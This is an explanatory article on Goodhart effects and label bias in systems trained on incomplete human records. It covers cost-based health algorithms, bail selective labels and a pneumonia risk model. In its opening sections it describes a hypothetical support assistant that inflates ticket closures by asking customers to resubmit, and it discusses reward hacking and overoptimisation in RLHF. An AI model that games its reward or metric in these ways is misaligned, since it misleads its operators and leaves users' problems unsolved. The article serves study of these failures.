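# Goodhart effects in AI systems trained on incomplete human data

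## What goes wrong when a system learns from partial records of people?

Machine-learning systems learn what to predict or do from records of people, such as their purchases, diagnoses, arrests, clicks and ratings. Those records serve a particular purpose, often billing or administration, and leave out much of what mattered to the people in them. A system can therefore draw a wrong conclusion even when every entry is correct. If it then acts to raise a recorded number, it can also destroy any connection between that number and what people wanted.

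Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant on its old support tickets. The software logged when each ticket opened and closed and what both sides wrote, but nobody recorded whether the customer's problem went away. The company rewards the assistant for closing tickets because closure is the only result it recorded.

The target is what the company and its customers care about, in this case a solved problem. The proxy is the recorded quantity that stands in for the target, in this case a closed ticket. An unmeasured factor is anything that affected the people or decisions in the data without appearing in it, such as a customer's patience or a phone call in which an agent solved the problem. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high values of the proxy, or how hard training pushes it towards them. A training run that tries millions of replies and reinforces the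 ones that close tickets applies far more pressure than a manager who glances at closure rates once a quarter.

### False inference and Goodhart effects

A company can misread its support tickets before it trains a system to close them. Suppose an analyst notices that tickets close sooner when the first reply is a link to a help page, and concludes that links solve problems. That conclusion may be false even though the log is accurate, because some customers who receive a link give up, and an abandoned ticket closes automatically after a week. More tickets of the same kind would not help, because none of them record whether the customer's problem was solved.

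*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes 2017 work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on which entries in a patient's electronic medical record best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none makes sense as a risk factor. The data showed only who had a billing code for a stroke, not who had suffered one, and a patient acquired that code by getting to a doctor, having the right tests and receiving the diagnosis. Insurance, time off work, childcare and bias in diagnosis all affected who received a code. So the model was largely separating people who used a lot of health care from people who did not.

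Fitting that model meant optimising it for predictive accuracy, which can make the source of the mistake harder to identify. But nobody had yet acted on its predictions, and a perfect fit to the billing codes would not have corrected the mistake.

In a Goodhart effect, the link between a proxy and its target weakens or reverses because something optimises the proxy. Suppose human agents closed 80 of every 100 support tickets and had solved the customer's problem in 72 of those 80. An analyst would be right to treat closure as good evidence of a solution in that data, since it was correct 90 per cent of the time. A newly trained assistant then closes 98 of every 100 tickets but solves only 60 of the problems. It has learned to ask customers to resubmit under another category, which closes the original ticket. A closed ticket now indicates a solved problem only about 61 per cent of the time.

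*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this formally, with M as the proxy and V as the target. A positive correlation between M and V in past data describes only outcomes that somebody observed. It does not guarantee that, when a system acts, the policy with the highest expected M will also have the highest expected V. The paper also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt. The result depends on the measure, the environment and the choices open to the system. For example, an assistant that could only send correct instructions or wait would probably do little damage by maximising closures. However, a theorem on incomplete objectives gives conditions under which continued optimisation does make people worse off.

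### Where the omission sits

In the ticket example, the most obvious gap is in the outcome. The log records whether a ticket was closed but not whether the problem was solved. Thomas and Uminsky list similar substitutions: clicks for what users like, test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. A well-known health-care algorithm similarly predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care. The gap can differ between people. If confident customers reopen a ticket when a fix fails and hesitant ones drop the matter, closure overstates the assistant's success especially with hesitant customers. Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the target that varies between people or groups.

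Records can also omit information that a person used to make a decision. For example, two tickets may look identical on screen, but an experienced agent escalates one because she heard alarm in the caller's voice. A system trained to imitate her gets the same inputs for both tickets but two different decisions. It can only average over the difference or attribute it to something that happens to correlate with it in the data, such as the caller's region.

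Some cases also never enter the record. Customers who gave up in the phone menu never opened a ticket. Bail decisions show the problem more clearly, because a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for cases in which a human made a certain decision. Bail records also have the previous gap, since the judge may have released people because of something visible in the courtroom but missing from the file.

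### Origins of the idea

The best-known statement of the problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering a measure of the money supply, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he wrote that he had meant the remark as a humorous throwaway line and had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

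Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, reached the same idea as Goodhart independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says he did so first. Campbell's version, usually cited from 1976, is that the more weight a society gives a number in its decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to the test.

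Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a line by Keith Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. By "target" she means the number people try to hit. In the ticket example, that number is called the proxy, and "target" refers to the solved problem.

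Goodhart effects arise once somebody relies on a measure. The opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described an earlier stage in a 1971 speech to a marketing conference. He called it the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who tried to run the Vietnam War by statistics. The first step is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought fine as far as it goes. The second is to disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, the third is to presume that the rest is unimportant, and the fourth is to declare that it does not exist. A learning system can reach the fourth step without anybody arguing for it, because a quantity that appears nowhere in the data, even indirectly, has no influence on what the system learns.

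### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by the single slogan. In its model, a "regulator" (whoever uses the measure) has a goal G but can observe only a metric M. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps every option whose M reaches a threshold and discards the rest.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Options with a very high M tend to have both a high G and favorable noise, so their G tends to be lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are not as good as their height suggests. If G and the noise both follow a normal curve with the same spread, an option 10 points above average on M is on average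 only 5 points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact metric. The effect is usually mild, though, because a higher M still means a higher expected G.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors. But when huge errors are much more common than a normal curve allows, and more common than equally huge values of the goal, a higher M can go with a lower G among the highest-scoring options.

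In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a rule linking readings to storm damage fails for the strongest winds. A model that fits a straight line to data from the middle of a curve fails in the same way when it scores options far out at the end. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because the proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then fail with little or no warning.

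Causal Goodhart involves intervention, while the other two need only selection. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a model that scores answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A system optimized for that score will then write longer answers that are no better.

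Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

Three of the four variants can occur without anyone gaming the measure. Regressional and extremal effects arise from selection alone, and causal effects from the regulator's own intervention. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, most people who cite Goodhart have the adversarial variant in mind, and they may feel safe once they have dealt with cheats. The variants are not always easy to tell apart. When the assistant asks customers to resubmit their tickets, the effect looks causal if we treat the assistant as the company's tool, and adversarial if we treat it as an agent responding to an incentive.

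Demski and Garrabrant write that, as optimisation gets stronger, the Goodhart variants appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that passes a trial under weak optimisation has therefore been tested against only some of them.

### How the systems are trained

Developers train a supervised predictive model on past cases, each with inputs (such as a patient's age and test results) and a recorded outcome, called the label. The model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into a prediction. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. People choose that function, including how heavily it penalizes missed cases relative to false alarms. Developers then test the model on cases they held back from training, because it may have fitted quirks of the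 training data.

A reward model is a predictive model whose label is a human judgement. Typically raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The model gives each answer a score, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a rater will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the parameters to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the model. The model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

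Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits the optimisation pressure. Human choices are no longer the only source of such scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists programs that check answers automatically and labels from other AI systems. Whatever its source, the score is a proxy for what developers want but cannot observe directly. According to the survey, high scores correlate with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then produces extremal Goodhart by moving the language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial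 features can dominate the score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the stage at which increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. It cites an experiment in which a fixed "gold" model replaced human judges. The gold score rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point.

RLHF can produce both failures in sequence. The reward model may learn something false from the raters' choices, for instance that people value length, and training then teaches the language model to exploit the mistake.

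## What if the recorded outcome is not the one that matters?

The best-documented case of label bias is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care. American health systems use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to its scores for patients at one large academic hospital, along with its inputs, the outcome it predicted and records of the patients' later health.

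### Equal scores, unequal illness

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the next. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them if it was above the 55th.

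Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients over the years 2013 to 2015. They took patients with the same score and counted the chronic conditions that were active in the year the score was about. If the score treated the groups alike as a measure of health, these averages would match:

E[H | score, Black] = E[H | score, White]

Average health differed between Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

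The disparity nearly vanished when the researchers compared costs instead of health. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than White patients with the same predicted costs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the difference was in the costs themselves.

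All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. The paper suggests several other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but does not measure how much each contributes. It also reports that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, roughly as one would expect if care often came late.

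The researchers ran a simulation to gauge the effect on enrolment. They swapped the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure comes from swaps that relied on patients' actual conditions in the coming year, which a hospital does not yet know when it scores the patients. No retrained algorithm produced it, so it is better read as a measure of the size of the disparity than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

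### The arithmetic of label bias

An invented example shows how this can happen without any prediction error. Suppose two groups of patients have equal need, measured as the dollar value of the care each patient ought to receive in a year. Hospitals provide and bill for 90 per cent of the care that patients in group A need, but 60 per cent in group B. An algorithm predicts every bill exactly, and the health system offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

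Cost equals need multiplied by the billed share, so the need at which a patient qualifies is:

- group A: 8 / 0.9 = 8.9
- group B: 8 / 0.6 = 13.3

A patient in group B must have 50% more need than a patient in group A to qualify for the same help. If a patient in each group had a need of 12, their bills would be 10.8 in group A and 7.2 in group B, and only the patient in group A would qualify. If need in both groups were spread evenly between 0 and 20, the programme would accept about 56% of group A and 33% of group B.

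The health system could lower the threshold for group B to 5.3, which would admit patients from both groups at a need of 8.9. But it would have to know the 90 and 60 per cent figures to do that, and billing records do not include care that patients needed but never got.

Random errors in the bills would be less of a problem. If hospitals billed for about 75 per cent of needed care in both groups, with some random variation between patients, the programme's predictions would be wrong for individual patients but would not systematically favour either group.

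### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent, using data held back from training.

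| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group was nearly twice as large with the chronic-condition model as with the total-cost model. A developer who looked only at the middle columns might still consider any of these models reasonable, because each did best on the outcome it was trained for and tolerably on the others.

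The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, changing nothing else in the system. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers then worked, reports a fall of 86 per cent, but the paper's counts give 84.

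Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because they made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily produce that difference. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each score band, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

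### When more information makes decisions worse

A health system that cannot change the label might try to compensate by giving the model more information about each patient. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding predictors can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every predictor they have, assuming that a useless one does no harm.

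Their main example is arrest as a proxy for offending. Judges in the United States often see a risk score when they decide whether to detain somebody before trial. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but developers train the score on records of later arrests and convictions. An arrest depends on what a person does and on how heavily police patrol the area. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used mobile phone movement to measure speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how much people sped.

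Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other is from a lightly policed one. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on how people behave, the person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. If developers add the neighbourhood to the model, it gets better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

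Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model will do better on the true outcome without a given predictor if, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. The same holds if its correlation with the true outcome is zero. Their proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with that predictor.

The rule follows from a more general equation. When developers add a predictor to a model of the proxy, the model's average squared error on the true outcome changes by

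V − 2C

V is the amount by which the new predictor reduces the unexplained variation in the proxy, so it cannot be negative. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other predictors. If C is zero or negative, adding a predictor that changes the predictions increases the error. Even a positive C must exceed half of V for the predictor to reduce the error, which is a stricter condition than the rule about signs.

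In a made-up example, arrests and offences are measured on the same scale, and a group of people with identical past records averages as many future arrests as future offences. Half live in heavily policed areas and have 1 more future arrest than average, while the other half have 1 fewer. Their offending differs in the same direction, but only by 0.4 either way. A model that predicts arrests without using neighbourhood will misjudge each person's offending by 0.4. One that uses neighbourhood will be off by 0.6, even though neighbourhood is positively correlated with both arrests and offending. If offending differed by 0.6 either way, including neighbourhood would help, reducing the error from 0.6 to 0.4.

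None of this applies if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. More information then generally improves predictions of both.

Using the rule requires knowing how the predictor relates to the true outcome, which nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the location of the arrest worked better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than people of the same age and arrest record elsewhere, and including it worked better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The decision to include location therefore depends on an assumption that arrest data cannot test.

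In health care they could check, because the data released with the 2019 study contain both costs and illnesses. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as age, sex and race. They then tested how well each model found patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. So a health system that only has a cost label may still improve its decisions by using less information. But the test removed all 22 predictors together, so it does not show which of them made the larger model worse.

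### Training on what patients report

Researchers can sometimes collect a label that is closer to the target than the one in the usual records. Slides published by the National Academies describe an example involving osteoarthritis of the knee, which Pierson, Cutler, Leskovec, Mullainathan and Obermeyer published in 2021. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and most of the difference remains among patients whose X-rays radiologists graded as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Or the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss physical damage that causes pain.

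A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not distinguish between these explanations, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 images from another 1,295 patients. If the network could use the X-rays to predict pain that the grades did not explain, that pain probably came from the knee.

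Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1. The grades therefore explained 9 per cent of the disparity and the predictions explained 43 per cent, or 4.7 times as much (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The predictions also explained 2.0 times as much of the gap between income groups as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

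The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

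Reported pain is not a pure measure of knee damage either, because stress and isolation can affect it. The design partly deals with this by giving the network only the image, so it can learn just the part of pain that an X-ray helps to predict. That part is small, as the network accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the grades. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using, and they had not yet tested it on an independent population.

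Labels like this are also harder to get. According to the slides, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much rarer.

### Are diagnoses a good enough label?

The chronic-condition label in the 2019 study looks much better than cost, but it is still a proxy. Like the stroke codes described earlier, it counts a condition only if the patient sees a doctor who looks for it and records it. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) list documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease, alongside cost as a proxy for need, in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, and warn that a label may record a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which unequal testing produced systematically biased training labels, and *Underrepresentation,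 Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care.

The arithmetic is the same as for costs. Suppose doctors record 90 per cent of chronic conditions in group A and 75 per cent in group B, and a programme accepts anyone with at least 5 recorded conditions. On average, a patient in group A would need about 5.6 actual conditions to qualify, and a patient in group B about 6.7. The distortion is smaller than in the billing example, but even a model that predicted recorded conditions perfectly would reproduce it.

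This does not undermine the main finding of the 2019 study. If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients than in White patients, the true difference in illness at equal scores was larger than 26.3 per cent. But the proposed remedy is less complete than the 84 per cent reduction suggests, because that figure counts only recorded conditions.

Later work supports the choice of a health label over a cost label, with similar limits. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, measured how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. They reasoned that if a label picks out comparable Black and White patients as high-risk, the two groups should be about equally hard to learn. They tested this on 1,024 patients with the same three labels as the 2019 study. Under the total-cost label, the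 difference between the groups was equivalent to needing about 1.4 times as much data. Under the chronic-condition label, they found no statistically significant difference. The method is useful for comparing labels quickly. But two groups can look alike in the records while doctors underdiagnose one of them, so the result does not show that the chronic-condition label captures need equally well in both.

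Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the synthetic data released with the 2019 study, which imitate the hospital's real patient records. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient would have. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the observed average of 1.36, but they underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'.

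Part of this gap arose because the score underestimated illness in the sickest patients of both groups, and a larger share of Black than White patients were among the sickest. Grouping similar patients did not remove the rest. Among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score still underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'.

The researchers also trained two otherwise identical models, one to predict cost and the other health. Switching from cost to health narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model had also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the switch removed this error, which a comparison by race alone would have missed. Modenesi and colleagues point out that their audit worked only because the data contained a better outcome than cost to compare against.

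These papers provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest. The health-care test by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues and the audit by Modenesi and colleagues both use synthetic copies of one hospital's records. The manufacturer's check covered a national population, but it examined the same algorithm. There is some reason to expect the problem in other algorithms, because Obermeyer and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. This work does not establish how large the disparity is in the other nine.

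Even a complete record of illness might not be the right label for this programme. Health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and these may not be the patients with the greatest need. Someone with many serious conditions may gain little from an extra nurse, while a less ill patient may avoid a hospital stay because of one. Health systems assume that need predicts benefit, which is plausible. To test this, they would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, because no patient's record contains both outcomes.

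## What if the people in the records knew things the records leave out?

In the mid-1990s researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. One method produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for these patients.

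The rule was nevertheless true of the records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both explanations rest on clinical judgement, not an experiment. According to a first-hand account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered the rule and said it was probably a true pattern.

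### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

An example with invented numbers shows how the pattern becomes dangerous. Suppose pneumonia would kill 25 of every 100 asthma patients treated at home, but kills only 5 of every 100 who go straight to intensive care. Doctors know this, so they send all asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care. Other pneumonia patients receive a mixture of treatments, and 11 of every 100 die. A model trained on these records estimates a 5 per cent risk of death for asthma patients, which is correct only as long as doctors keep treating them the same way.

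The hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home. Asthma patients have the lowest predicted risk, so they go home, lose the intensive care that had kept them alive, and die at a rate of 25 per cent. The records and the decision involve two different quantities:

- P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05
- P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 0.25

The model estimates each patient's risk of death given the care that patients usually received, but the hospital needs to know the risk without that care. Unlike in a case of label bias, the records track the right outcome and every death is entered correctly, but the treatment is missing. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed has 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, covering medical history, examination findings, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. None of them describes the care the patient went on to receive.

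Whether the model is good therefore depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same kind of model as good for a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. A hospital would have to repair the model before using it to choose treatments.

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. However, they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then learn to recommend sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method.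 It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a type of model that graphs each input's contribution. Given a patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as higher risk 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. It again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care also explains the last two patterns, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits those parts of the model.

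It helps to see a suspicious pattern, but correcting it takes knowledge from outside the records. If the hospital sets the effect of asthma to zero, the model treats an asthma patient like anyone else with the same symptoms, which is still too optimistic if asthma is dangerous at home. If the hospital makes the effect positive, someone has to choose its size. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining the model may not work either. Caruana and colleagues note that this can change the effects of inputs correlated with asthma, so the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, for instance. The cleanest solution would be to vary patients' care at random and compare the outcomes, but that would usually be unethical.

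### Outcomes only for selected people

The pneumonia records at least contain an outcome for every patient, while bail records lack outcomes for some defendants due to the selective labels described earlier. Banks and employers have the same problem because a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hires.

Let Y = 1 if a released defendant fails to appear in court, let X be the information in the defendant's file, and let D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant. A court that wants to predict the behaviour of everybody with a given file needs P(Y = 1 | X). But as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, a model trained on recorded outcomes estimates

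P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

This is the failure rate among defendants with that file whom a judge chose to release.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty have family who will make sure they get to court, and 10 per cent of this group would fail to appear if released. The other 50 have no such support, and 50 per cent of them would fail to appear. The files do not mention family, but the judge can see who has come to the hearing. She releases 45 of the defendants with support and 5 of those without.

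On average, 4.5 of the 45 defendants released from the first group and 2.5 of the 5 released from the second will fail to appear. That is 7 of 50, so the failure rate in the records is 14 per cent. If the judge had released everybody, an average of 5 defendants in the first group and 25 in the second would have failed to appear, a rate of 30 per cent.

A model trained on these records will correctly learn a 14 per cent risk and apply it to all 100 defendants, since it cannot tell them apart. If the court then releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20 per cent, it will release all 100, and 30 will fail. Ten times as many records from the same judge would only make the 14 per cent estimate more precise.

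The two probabilities are equal if the judge's decision depends only on the file, or on things unrelated to whether the defendant returns. Statisticians then call the outcomes "missing at random", given the file. A judge who tossed a coin for defendants with identical files would produce better training data than the judge in the example but make worse decisions.

Some kinds of defendant may have no recorded outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder, among others, may be ineligible for release before trial. A model can still produce a score for them, but only by extrapolating from people who were eligible.

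### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had to deal with selective labels when they asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants, using current charge, criminal record and age to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court.

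In one policy simulation, jailing defendants in order of predicted risk reduced crime, defined in the main analysis as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number jailed. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

A simulation of this kind has to estimate outcomes for the defendants whom judges jailed, and the natural way to do so is to use the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. In the invented example, the simulation would assume that the 50 jailed defendants would fail at a rate of 14 per cent, when their true rate is 46 per cent. An algorithm that released some of them would therefore look much better than it was.

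Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used the fact that some judges release more people than others. Judges in the same court see similar defendants because cases are assigned almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 16 fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 60 of a similar 100, of whom 10 fail to appear. From the lenient judge's 80, the algorithm picks the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If 8 of those 20 had failed to appear, jailing them would leave 60 released defendants and 8 failures, compared with 10 under the strict judge. Both groups contain 60 people, and their outcomes are on record because all of them were in fact released. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this method, called contraction, in 2017.

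*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) summarises the result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges. This is evidence that people who know things the file leaves out do not always decide better. The strict judges had seen the defendants in person, but whatever they learned from that did not make up for their mistakes in ranking defendants by risk.

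But contraction tests only how well an algorithm selects additional people to jail from a group that a lenient judge has already screened. The 20 defendants whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the algorithm benefits from anything the judge noticed in the courtroom. The method cannot show what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges and released people whom even the lenient judge would have jailed.

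### Omitted payoffs

A judge may also depart from the algorithm because she has aims besides getting defendants back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs. Suppose one defendant has a 20 per cent chance of failing to appear but has threatened a former partner, and another has a 25 per cent chance and has threatened nobody. The judge jails the first and releases the second. An algorithm that ranks defendants only by their chance of failing to appear would do the opposite, and the court's statistics would improve. If nobody records what happens to the former partner, those statistics will not show any harm that results.

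Even a perfect prediction of court attendance would not resolve this disagreement, because the judge is weighing an outcome that the algorithm does not predict. In the family support example, by contrast, the judge had information that would have improved the prediction of attendance.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the judges' possible aims that they could measure. They report that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulations, and that an algorithm could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities. These results make it less likely that the apparent gains came from sacrificing something else that judges cared about. They cannot rule out harm to aims for which there are no records, such as keeping a defendant's children out of care.

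An unexplained decision may also be a mistake. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) studies antibiotic prescribing in primary care with a model that lets doctors differ both in how they value the outcomes and in how well they predict them, and finds that their diagnostic skill varies widely. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to patients with a low predicted chance of bacterial infection may be especially worried about leaving an infection untreated, or may be poor at recognising one. The prescriptions may look the same in either case, but a machine prediction is much more useful to a doctor who is poor at recognising infections.

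### What the repairs assume

All the proposed repairs for selective labels replace the missing outcomes with an assumption. Contraction assumes judges see similar defendants, and it works only if some judges are much more lenient than others.

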